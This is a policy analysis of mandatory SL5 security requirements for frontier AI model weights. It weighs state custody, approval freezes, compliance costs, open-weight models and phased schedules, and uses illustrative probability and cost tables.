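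These agencies neglected precautions that were well within their means, so their record doesn't prove that a government determined to build an SL5 site would fail. But it suggests that official approval is an unreliable sign of security, because the CIA's network was certified and accredited when the employee stole from it.

The public record also omits the secrets that governments kept and any thefts that nobody discovered. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public cases therefore can't show how often a government keeps its secrets.

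### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, and at SL3 they differed mainly over details. They disagreed more fundamentally about the top two levels, where views ranged from SL3 measures stopping everyone to nothing seriously hindering an OC5 operation. RAND doesn't report how many people held each view or what jobs they had. That information would be useful because only six of the 32 experts were government national security personnel, the group most likely to have seen such an operation from the inside.

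RAND's other findings count against the optimists. The experts helped to score 38 attack methods by how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. Eight were probably out of reach for OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a system built only to stop OC3 attackers would have no particular defence against those methods. The optimists could still be right if top attackers seldom need those eight methods, but that would depend on what the attackers choose to do.

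The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which are central to the draft SL5 standard. Some thought these limits were an extremely useful defence and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

Two people in an online forum debated a more precise target. One proposed that a top-priority Chinese operation, meaning one of the country's three most important cyberattacks of the year, should have only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights within two years. The other, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in use for that long against such an effort. The second person thought that RAND had left out several standard espionage techniques, and that no organisation would accept the isolation and supply chain controls it did include. This person had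 often told clients what the highest assurance would require, and the clients had refused, installed something much weaker and treated it as equivalent.

This is one person's experience, and neither participant offered a test that could settle the matter. But the proposed forum target, an 80 per cent chance of keeping the weights for two years, is clear enough to compare with other definitions. If the risk stays constant, the chance falls to about 57 per cent over five years. That might be acceptable if rivals could build an equally good model within two years, because the old weights would no longer be worth much. Dean's definition requires a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attempt that lasts up to two months. If a state made twelve independent attempts in two years, a project that only just met this definition would have a 54 per cent chance of keeping its weights through all of them,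 well below the forum target.

If the pessimists are right, an SL5 rule that required a real chance of stopping these operations would halt state projects as well as private ones. If the rule required only a checklist of security measures, a government could install the air gap, guards and shielding, and officials could approve the site even if a foreign agency was still likely to steal the weights. This resembles the weak substitution that the second forum participant described, and governments would be especially tempted by it when judging their own projects.

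### Arguments for state custody

A state project could be safer than a private one even if neither reached SL5. Supporters of state custody point first to legal powers. Besides vetting people, a government can use the Espionage Act to prosecute those who mishandle national defence information, with heavier penalties than for ordinary theft of government property. But Snowden and Martin were both subject to such laws and took classified material anyway. Congress could also increase the penalties for stealing privately held weights without moving the weights into state custody.

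Counterintelligence is a stronger argument for state projects. Decrypted Soviet cables exposed Fuchs, and no company could have intercepted and read them. But he confessed in early 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. Discovering a theft of weights months late would be worse, because the thief could have been running the model since the first day. Warnings are more useful before a theft, but the government can share those without taking custody of the weights. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), wants the government to share such warnings.

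A state project would also be under less commercial pressure, with no subscribers to serve and less of the incentive to underinvest in security that IAPS sees in private companies. These are real advantages, but governments work under deadlines too. The CIA's investigators found that the unit that lost the hacking tools had rushed to meet "growing and critical mission needs" and put building weapons ahead of securing its systems. Other parts of the agency ran their own computer systems outside central control because they wanted speed. A government racing China to build advanced AI would probably be tempted to put speed ahead of security too.

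### Arguments against it

The most serious objection is that state custody would concentrate power. A government with sole control of the most capable models could use them to monitor or hack its domestic opponents, who would have nothing comparable. Supporters reply that power is also concentrated when a handful of companies control the technology, and that elected leaders answer to voters and courts in a way that chief executives don't. This is a good reply as long as voters and courts can find out what the government is doing, which is harder when the project is secret.

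Secrecy also makes security failures harder for outsiders to find. The CIA finished its report in October 2017, but the public could not read even a redacted copy until Senator Ron Wyden released one in 2020. Supporters can answer that congressional committees can see classified material, and that the House committee used that access to uncover the unfinished repairs at the NSA. Companies keep quiet about breaches too. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. But a law could require companies to report breaches publicly, while a government could classify reports of its own breaches.

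State custody might also intensify the race between countries. The Cairo Review argues that the more Washington treats frontier AI as a strategic asset, the more reason Beijing has to see American developers as part of a national security project and tighten control over its own. Supporters could reply that Beijing probably sees them that way already, and that two governments could negotiate limits more easily if they controlled the projects directly. The Cairo Review also cites an OpenAI executive's proposal for an international body modelled on the nuclear inspection agency, possibly with China as a member. Such a body could oversee private developers as well as state projects, so an agreement would not depend on state custody.

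After a takeover, a government might also lose some of the researchers it needs. The Cairo Review identifies this risk in China, and it would probably be greater in the United States, where researchers have more employers to choose from. Higher pay might keep some of them, but others would object to military work or to living under security restrictions.

### A single Western project

The largest version of state custody would combine Western frontier development in one project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A single project would need fewer copies of the weights and could bring the best defenders together, but spies could also focus their efforts on it.

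In the earlier illustration, where defences stop four top-priority attempts in five, the chance that all five attempts fail is about 33 per cent, whether the attackers target five different developers or the same one each time. Merging the developers would help only if the combined project had better defences. If it stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance would rise to 59 per cent. But if the merger also made the project so attractive that states tried ten times instead of five, the chance would fall to 35 per cent, erasing almost all of the gain.

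A successful theft would probably also do more damage, because a thief who robs the only project gets the best model the West has. If several developers were competing, the thief might get the second- or third-best model instead.

### Rivals on the approving body and the host state

Another problem with an international approving body is that its members would probably include the states most able to steal the weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation campaigns against leading American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It doesn't require stealing weights, and an air gap doesn't prevent it if the developer sells access to the model. The accusation still gives American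 officials a reason to distrust a body on which China has a seat. Chinese officials also have reason to distrust a body that includes the United States, because American intelligence agencies are among the world's most capable hackers.

Applying for approval could help a thief. If the board included officials from rival states, an application like the one in *Certified Safe* would give them a guide to the defences, and a test attack by one member's specialists would reveal even more.

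The body could reduce this risk by limiting what each inspector sees. Chemical weapons inspection rules already let a state cover sensitive equipment if it shows compliance another way. Inspectors of an AI site might, for example, check that the hardware limit on outgoing data works without learning the layout of the whole network. But inspectors who see less have to take more on trust, and SL5 is meant to stop attackers who exploit small oversights.

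No inspection can protect the weights from the government of the country where they are stored. RAND assumes in most of its analysis that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that securing weights will be significantly harder for organisations whose own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. RAND's list of attack methods includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and a host government could carry out either with little interference. It could also get a copy without force by passing a law that required the developer to hand one over.

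An international project could choose a host with modest intelligence services, but that host might also be less able to keep out stronger foreign services. Members could encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among themselves, so that no single government could unlock them. This would protect a copy in storage, but during training the chips have to work with the weights, and the host would have physical control of the chips.

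An international SL5 rule would therefore have to specify whether the host government counts as an attacker. If it does, no site in the United States or China could plausibly qualify, whoever owned it. If it doesn't, the other members would have to accept that the host could take the weights from any approved site on its territory.

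## What a hard requirement would do to approvals and to the industry

If a regulator settled these definitions and then required SL5 from every applicant with no transition period, nobody would receive approval at first, because no developer has shown that it meets the standard. The outcome would then depend on who could reach SL5 soonest and how firmly the regulator held to the requirement. Approvals might stay frozen for years. The largest companies might build their own SL5 sites, or training might move into government ones. Developers might leave for countries outside the regime, or the regulator might weaken the standard until somebody passed.

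### Approvals stop

The freeze would last until an applicant reached SL5, unless the regulator granted a waiver or the law exempted a developer. That could take until 2028 on the industry task force's schedule, or until at least mid-2031 on the most cautious published estimate.

During a freeze on training runs, developers could keep selling their existing models and improve the results by using more computing power for each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computing power per answer helps about as much as using five times as much in training. On that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual computing power per answer would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶, well above the 10²⁶ threshold at which *Certified Safe* would require approval. Ord adds that many current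 techniques seem to reach a plateau beyond which more computing power doesn't help, although OpenAI's o3 model made use of 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

Better algorithms would open a second gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 over a three-year freeze. By the end, a developer could stay just under the threshold and still train a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁷ operations at the start.

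The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to regulate far more developers. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 forecast that the cost of training a model with threshold-level capabilities would fall from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028. Defining frontier runs by capability instead of computing power would cause the same problem, because during a freeze the best existing models would remain the best while the cost of matching them kept falling. Eventually the regulator would have to require SL5 from start-ups and university departments.

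### Whether a halt is the purpose or a defect

Someone who thinks frontier AI is advancing too fast could regard the freeze as the purpose of the rule. On this view, if a model is so dangerous that only SL5 would make it safe to keep, nobody should create it before SL5 exists. Similarly, a laboratory has to build its containment rooms before it brings in a virus, and people accept that delay. A security condition also has an advantage over an open-ended moratorium, because developers can end the halt by meeting the condition.

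*Certified Safe* treats delay in approvals as a defect. It notes that approval rules have held back nuclear energy and says the national security stakes are higher in AI. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict security rules could help Chinese competitors that do not face similar ones.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether rivals would stop too. Suppose American developers are one year ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept training, a three-year American freeze would almost certainly erase that lead, whereas theft would erase it only if someone stole the right model. Supporters of a halt can reply that theft is worse than being overtaken, because the thief catches up overnight and the owner may not know, and that a lead is worth little if it consists of models that nobody can guard. Neither reply removes the disadvantage of stopping alone, which an international freeze would largely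 avoid if China observed it.

A security requirement is also an awkward tool for anyone who wants a halt for reasons other than theft. The freeze would end as soon as one developer reached SL5, even if its model could escape human control or its owner planned to misuse it. Anyone who would still want a halt at that point needs a rule that tests the model itself rather than the developer's security.

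### Only the largest firms survive

If money were enough to reach SL5, the freeze would end first for the richest companies. The following example uses assumed figures chosen for easy arithmetic. Three developers have compute budgets of $50 billion, $5 billion and $0.5 billion, and each has to pay $5 billion for security. The last two columns assume that they instead share one secure site, which also costs $5 billion to protect and charges each developer in proportion to its use.

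| Developer | Compute budget | Security cost alone | Share of budget | Fee at a shared site | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $50 billion | $5 billion | 10% | $4.5 billion | 9% |
| Medium | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% | $450 million | 9% |
| Small | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | 1,000% | $45 million | 9% |

If each developer works alone, the large one pays a surcharge, the medium one has to double its spending, and the small one cannot continue. If they share a site, their combined budget is $55.5 billion, and each pays the same share of its own budget, about 9 per cent ($5 billion ÷ $55.5 billion).

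But the arrangement is fragile, because the large developer saves only about $500 million by sharing. Three competitors in one building would need separate enclaves and staff, and each would worry about the others' spies. If this raised the security cost from $5 billion to $6 billion, everyone would pay 10.8 per cent, and the large developer would pay less on its own. If it left and the cost returned to $5 billion, the other two would have to pay 91 per cent. A shared site therefore needs either a commitment from its largest customer or a subsidy.

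According to *Certified Safe*, subsidies could easily fix the burden on small and new firms, and the regulator could fund them through fees on applicants. This is plausible if approval costs a few million dollars. In the example, reducing the burden on the medium and small developers to 10 per cent would cost about $9.5 billion if each built its own site. By comparison, *Certified Safe* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's medical safety work received $2.4 billion from user fees in 2024.

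Some security costs would rise with the size of the site, since a bigger site needs more guards and more shielded racks. Suppose instead that security costs $2 billion plus 6 per cent of the compute budget. The large developer still pays 10 per cent of its compute budget and the other two pay 46 and 406 per cent, so the gap is smaller but remains.

The small developer might not last long at the frontier even without the rule. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A developer with $0.5 billion could pay for perhaps one run now and none at the costs projected for late 2027. The rule would most affect the medium developer, which can afford to train frontier models but not to double its costs.

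*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that compliance will cost only a small fraction of what developers spend. That prediction is reasonable for the duties it discusses, such as notifying the government of a training run and sharing safety test results. It would be much less accurate for SL5, except for the largest developers.

Large firms may also get through the process faster. *Certified Safe* notes that regulators tend to approve products from frequent applicants sooner and with less evidence. Customers would then have fewer suppliers to choose from. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), which models how AI vendors respond to outside pressure, argues that the cost of switching vendors weakens the market pressure on them to fix problems. If two or three companies held all the approvals, a dissatisfied customer would have little leverage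 over any of them.

### Training moves into state facilities

Training would move into government sites only if a government finished one before private developers finished theirs. A sudden rule would not make that happen quickly. In a plan for IFP, Nevo puts the cost of full-scale sites in the tens of billions of dollars and says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against top-priority state operations. The government would therefore start from roughly the same place as the companies, and a freeze would come before any move to government sites.

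The planned prototypes would not make frontier training possible under a hard requirement, because they are not meant for full training runs. They could protect a model in an emergency if it proved, after training, to be critical to secure. But that model would have been trained at a less secure site, which a hard requirement would forbid.

The $80 billion budget would also limit how much training could move. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, so the budget would buy about two before paying for any extra security. By their power-use figures, one gigawatt could power slightly more than the 550,000 AI chips at Colossus 2, a single site owned by SpaceXAI.

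A government site that charged by use would probably attract smaller developers first. In the example, they save most of their security costs by sharing a site, while the large developer loses little by building its own and keeps control of its schedule. The industry could then split, with the largest developers training privately and the rest depending on the state.

Nevo does not propose a hard rule, and argues that having the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. An immediate requirement would lose that advantage, because developers would have to meet SL5 before it was available.

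### Training moves abroad

Developers facing a long freeze would have a strong reason to train in a country without the rule, and some already have other reasons to go. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes years-long waits for grid connections in parts of the United States and local bans on new data centres. Some foreign governments offer plentiful energy, quick permits and large subsidies, and Gulf states can provide capital. Training is also easier to move abroad than serving users, because users get faster answers from a nearby data centre, while a training run can happen almost anywhere.

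The cost of security alone would rarely justify a move. A new one-gigawatt site would cost the large developer nearly eight times the $5 billion it would spend on security. Moving would make sense mainly if the developer was about to build a new site anyway or expected the freeze to last for years.

The regulator could also make moving difficult by applying the rule to its own country's companies wherever they train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part in the regulatory scheme. This threat could be powerful because developers have few other sources of such chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. If both joined the scheme, a developer would have few places to go. But if only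 the United States joined, Chinese developers could continue where they were, and the technological lead might move to China even if no American company relocated.

A developer that did move abroad to avoid the requirement might end up with worse security than before. Brookings warns that a host government may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and could use its control over an expensive site as leverage in a dispute. War is a risk too. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

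### The regulator weakens the standard

Weakening the standard would take less time and money than any other way out of the freeze. The regulator could accept a checklist instead of evidence that a site would stop OC5 attackers, or let companies certify themselves. This would be most likely if the regulator lacked the staff to test applicants properly and faced strong pressure to approve someone.

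The best evidence on how security rules work in practice comes from the American compliance regimes that Mitch and colleagues examined in a 2025 RAND study. They give the number of regimes as seven, but their overview lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, defence contractors' data, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also reviewed the literature and conducted 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, but spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers.

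From this material, the team designed four approaches for AI and compared them:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards for developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for developers that want to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Voluntary certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
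| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The approach rated highest for security is also rated the most burdensome for industry. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on how secure regulated organisations became to say which kind of regime works best, so they based the ratings on reasoning about incentives and legal powers. That reasoning is sensible, because a mandatory regime covers companies that would rather not take part, while a voluntary one has to stay easy enough to keep companies from leaving.

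The mandatory approach would generally aim for SL3 and SL4, with the strictest duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only the optional federal scheme includes SL5, for models that handle secret or top-secret data. An immediate SL5 requirement for every frontier developer would therefore be considerably harsher than the option the study rates as most burdensome.

The older regimes show several ways in which a demanding standard can weaken:

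- **Backlogs.** The federal cloud programme took so long to authorise providers that some agencies used uncertified ones.
- **Self-certification.** The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic measures such as multi-factor authentication.
- **Poor tests.** Some of the scanners used to check payment-card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
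- **Too few inspectors.** The number of staff investigating health-data breaches fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.

AI regulators may have similar problems. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites research finding that the bodies overseeing the European Union's AI Act have too few resources for the evidence they must assess. But an AI regulator could inspect each frontier developer closely because there are only a handful, whereas the health-data rules cover more than a million organisations.

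Fines alone would not be enough to enforce the standard. Mitch and colleagues describe a mandatory scheme that caps total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, and they suggest 2 per cent. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 billion, much less than the assumed $5 billion cost of SL5. The regulator could also suspend training, which is the stronger threat. But the older regimes use their harshest penalties sparingly and usually give organisations time to fix problems. The proposed AI scheme would do the same, allowing perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure. A developer that needed three years to reach SL5 would miss that deadline, and the regulator would have to either stop its training or accept weaker security.

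These incentives point towards a freeze followed by a weaker standard.

### Developers in countries that cannot supply SL5

A hard rule would create a special problem for developers whose governments lack the intelligence services to test a site against OC5 attacks or warn of them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the 50 top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States and China, and conclude that no other state is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. Europe, for example, plans four or five large AI sites with about 100,000 chips each, which together would have roughly as many chips as Colossus 2.

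In the short term, an SL5 rule would add few countries to those already excluded by cost, but it could make their exclusion last longer. Several European governments could pool their money and chips fairly easily, but to supply SL5 together they might also have to share intelligence sources and hacking techniques, which governments are much more reluctant to do.

A developer in one of these countries could ask Washington for help, but its training would then depend on a foreign government. The American export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, showed allies how quickly they could lose access to American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order at first made no exception for allies. They also report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare the situation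 with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the power to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

Governments in this position might refuse to join an international SL5 regime. To persuade them, members with SL5 sites could guarantee allied developers a share of the space there on published terms. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend similar negotiated guarantees for access to models, along with regional pooling.

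Their fallback for smaller states is to run models at home instead of training them, at a cost they estimate at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A strict SL5 rule could undermine this as well. A government that wants to run a model on its own computers needs a copy of the weights, and an approved developer could not supply one unless the government's site also met SL5. Otherwise, the government would have to use a model whose developer publishes the weights.

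### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers, including Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A rule requiring permanent secrecy would ban them from releasing frontier models this way. For example, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes an air gap and data limits to keep weights from getting out, and publishing the model would defeat that purpose.

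A regulator could require secrecy only until release. A developer that planned to publish its weights would then spend billions guarding them first. Secrecy during training would allow the regulator to test the model and block publication if it proved too dangerous. But the developer would learn only after training whether it could publish, so it could not be sure of recovering its costs.

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing them improves security. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The same week, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the US government to base safeguards on a model's capabilities, users and deployment instead of on whether its weights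 are published. Woodward and Rogoyski also value open weights as a hedge, because no government can switch off a copy that another country already holds.

The case against publishing model weights is that users can train away the safeguards and that the models are becoming dangerous. When British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The lower rate is still worrying because an attacker can try as often as they like.

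An American SL5 requirement would stop Meta from publishing a frontier model but leave Moonshot free to do so in China. The requirement would also become less valuable as foreign open-weight models improved, because a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one. American developers could end up paying for SL5 to protect a small lead.

The regulator could let developers publish models that had fallen behind the frontier. This would preserve some of the benefits for researchers and smaller states, but it would not satisfy defenders who need to match the newest attacks or companies whose customers choose them for having the best model.

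### When running the model is the main cost

Ord offers a reason to worry less about both stealing and publishing model weights. If developers stopped making training runs much larger and improved performance mainly by using more computing power for each answer, a thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for every answer. An open-weight model that was expensive to run would also be less useful to most people, and less dangerous in the hands of criminals with few chips.

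How far this reduces the danger depends on what the thief wants the model for. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. A foreign company that plans to spend $9 billion running it would save 10 per cent of its total costs by stealing it. An intelligence agency that needs only $10 million of computing power to search for flaws in another country's power grid would save 99 per cent. The argument is therefore stronger for commercial theft than for espionage or sabotage. The states behind OC5 attacks also tend to have plenty of chips.

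It also depends on when developers use the extra computing power. They can let a model think at length during training, then teach a new model to give the same answers more quickly. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. It searched through thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than it would have picked without searching, then trained itself to pick those moves right away, and repeated the process. The benefits of the searching ended up in the weights. Weights produced this way would be more valuable to steal, because a thief would get the results of the long thinking without having to repeat it.

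The evidence is mixed on whether spending is shifting from training models to running them. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's 2026 judgement that AI's energy use has shifted decisively in that direction, but also a 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. Training costs are projected to rise to $1 billion or more per model, which suggests that stealing the weights would still save a thief a large and growing expense.

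## Whether phased requirements avoid the result

An SL5 requirement that took effect immediately would halt approvals until somebody met it. A phased requirement would start at a level developers can already reach and rise from there, so they could keep training while they built stronger defences. This would avoid confining frontier training to state-backed projects if private developers reached each level before it became mandatory. If they fell behind, phasing would only postpone the halt.

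The table compares five ways a regulator could phase the requirement and shows which premise of the confinement claim each one removes.

| Design | Condition for approval | Premise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Levels tied to capability | The security level that matches the planned model's forecast abilities | That approval requires SL5, until a model reaches the highest capability level |
| Levels tied to dates | The level in force that year, such as SL3 in 2027, SL4 in 2029 and SL5 in 2031 | That the approving body does not delay the requirement |
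| Milestones | Agreed steps towards SL5, completed on schedule | That approval requires SL5, as long as the developer keeps to the schedule |
| Training first, SL5 afterwards | A lower level during training, then an SL5 site for the finished weights | That approval to train requires SL5 |
| State facility with private tenants | Training in an SL5 site that the government provides | That private developers cannot get SL5 soon |

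A phased schedule gives a company more time, but not access to intelligence files. If SL5 turns out to require government vetting and testing, a private developer will still depend on a government when the final phase begins.

### Capability levels and dates

Tying security to capability puts the strictest protection on the most dangerous models. A regulator might require SL3 by default, SL4 for a model that could help design new biological weapons, and SL5 for one that could automate AI research. But it would have to decide before training which of these capabilities a planned model would have, and developers have found this hard to judge even after training.

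Anthropic used capability triggers for more than two years and found them far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

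Automated AI research is even harder to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at AI that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or at a doubling in the rate of AI progress that AI itself plausibly caused. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

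Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much, because the overall pace stays the same. That choice is defensible because steady progress gives less reason to fear a sudden acceleration. But if a regulator copied the definition, AI might do most of the research at a company without ever triggering the SL5 requirement.

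Developers would also have a financial reason to avoid the trigger. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring costly measures or a pause. An SL5 trigger could cost billions of dollars, so the incentive would be stronger. A regulator would need its own evaluators with good access to the models. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside companies.

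Fixed dates avoid disputes over what a model can do, and they let developers order chips and buildings years ahead. However, the schedule would not adjust to how fast AI improves. If a model that could automate AI research arrived in 2027, the dates in the table would leave it below SL5 for four years. If progress stalled, developers would spend billions protecting models that posed little danger.

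A deadline can also arrive before anyone knows how to enforce it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds this problem in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal AI law, whose most important duties depend on tests and auditors that do not exist yet. Khan compares it with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. An SL5 deadline would have the same weakness, since the field has no agreed test for SL5. Congress could set the deadline to run from the date the regulator publishes a test, but a slow regulator would then delay the whole schedule.

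### Milestones and the six-month switch

The SL5 Task Force (Thiergart and colleagues) wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to, a goal that suits a milestone rule. A developer would need to have already finished everything that takes years, such as shielded buildings, chips with the right protections and a system for vetting staff. The measures that disrupt research most, such as disconnecting the network and banning unsigned code, could wait until the last six months.

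A regulator could make its approvals depend on this preparation. A developer might have to sign a chip contract before its next frontier run, finish a shielded building before the following one, and later survive a test attack on a small working enclave. Inspectors can check a contract or a building much more easily than they can predict whether a site would stop a foreign intelligence agency. A developer that missed a milestone would lose only its own approval, so its delay would not stop its competitors.

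AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, also favours building the option early. According to the site, reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, though this view is based on impressions from conversations with security specialists. It suggests starting with the work that AI will speed up least. On that advice, the earliest milestones should cover construction and chips, and software could come later.

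Milestones work only if developers can't meet them without actually improving security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows how a company can postpone its own milestones. Anthropic planned a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. It promised to list the components it needed and give a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May 2026. Shortly before that date, it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It also said it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

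In October, Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype and run workloads in it to measure the lost productivity. It had also begun using some of the controls day to day, but had given little attention to physical security. It judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. That seems fair for a research project, and a working prototype after a delay of four and a half months is encouraging. But physical protection is one of the slowest parts of SL5 to build, so a regulator could not let developers leave it until last and assess themselves.

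### Training first and moving the weights later

A developer could train at SL3 or SL4 and then move the finished weights into an SL5 site like the one in RAND's August 2026 design. RAND thinks proven technology is enough to build one now, although the design still needs detailed plans and prototypes.

RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use, because they operate under tight limits, such as fixed software and few connections. A company with millions of online customers would have to keep serving them from other sites, where every copy of the weights would have weaker protection.

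These limits are central to the design's security. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar approach, with custom equipment, no networking and very few people on site. A security practitioner involved in that work concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". A training site is much more like a general-purpose data centre, because its software has to keep changing.

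The weights would be exposed throughout training, both in the chips that update them and in the regularly saved copies. Early copies are worth little, but a thief inside the training site can wait for the last one. Engineers then also need access to the weights to refine and test the model. A foreign agency may already have a copy by the time a courier takes the weights to the SL5 site.

The training site may always hold valuable weights, because a developer that wants to improve its model needs a copy where engineers can change the software. A company that releases an updated version every few months would therefore keep one copy at the SL5 site and another at the less secure training site, and a thief would target the second.

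The move still has some value. Suppose the model spends a year at the training site and a second year at the SL5 site, with no copies left behind. A state makes one top-priority attempt every six months. The training site stops half of these attempts and the SL5 site stops four in five. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the first year:

| Where the weights are kept | Chance of no theft in two years |
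|---|---|
| Training site throughout | 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% |
| Training site, then SL5 site | 0.5² × 0.8² = 16% |
| SL5 throughout | 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% |

Moving the weights more than doubles the chance of keeping them secure, but that chance is still far lower than if SL5 had been in place from the start. The design is most useful when a model is found after training to be more dangerous than forecast, because its owner could then move one copy to secure storage and delete the rest.

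### Renting space from the government

If the government provided an SL5 site, private developers could train there as tenants and keep the weights. But they would all be state-backed until a private SL5 site opened, because they would have nowhere else to train.

Sharing a site also creates security problems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a "Trust Dilemma" in data centres with several tenants. The owner of a model has to protect it from the operator and the other tenants, while the operator has to protect the building from the tenants' code. For instance, if a chip's memory is not properly cleared after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what is left. A government could reduce this risk by giving each developer its own chips, but some of them would then sit idle between runs.

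### A worked timeline

Suppose a capability rule takes effect today. Private developers need 36 months to reach SL5, but a planned model reaches the capability level that requires it after 18 months. The gap is:

36 − 18 = 18 months

The regulator could bar private developers from starting new runs above the trigger during those 18 months, while letting them continue below it. An immediate rule would cause the same halt, but sooner and for more models.

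It could instead grant a waiver. Private training would continue, but the new weights would have weaker protection. If a state made three attempts to steal a model during the 18 months and the site had an even chance of stopping each one, the chance of keeping the weights would be 0.5³, or one in eight. If the gap were six months and the state made only one attempt, the chance would be one in two. A waiver is therefore much easier to defend near the end of the work than at the beginning.

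A state facility would fill the whole gap only if it opened by month 18. Nevo's plan allows two to three years just to develop the tools for SL5, so a government that started when the rule took effect would probably be late. If its site opened in month 24, developers would pause for six months and then rent space for 12. The confinement claim would be true of all models above the trigger during that year, but not after private sites opened in month 36, provided the government let its tenants leave.

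The gap changes by a month for every month's change in either number. The next table gives its length in months for other assumptions.

| Time needed for SL5 | Trigger after 3 months | Trigger after 18 months | Trigger after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 months | 33 | 18 | 0 |
| 54 months | 51 | 36 | 18 |

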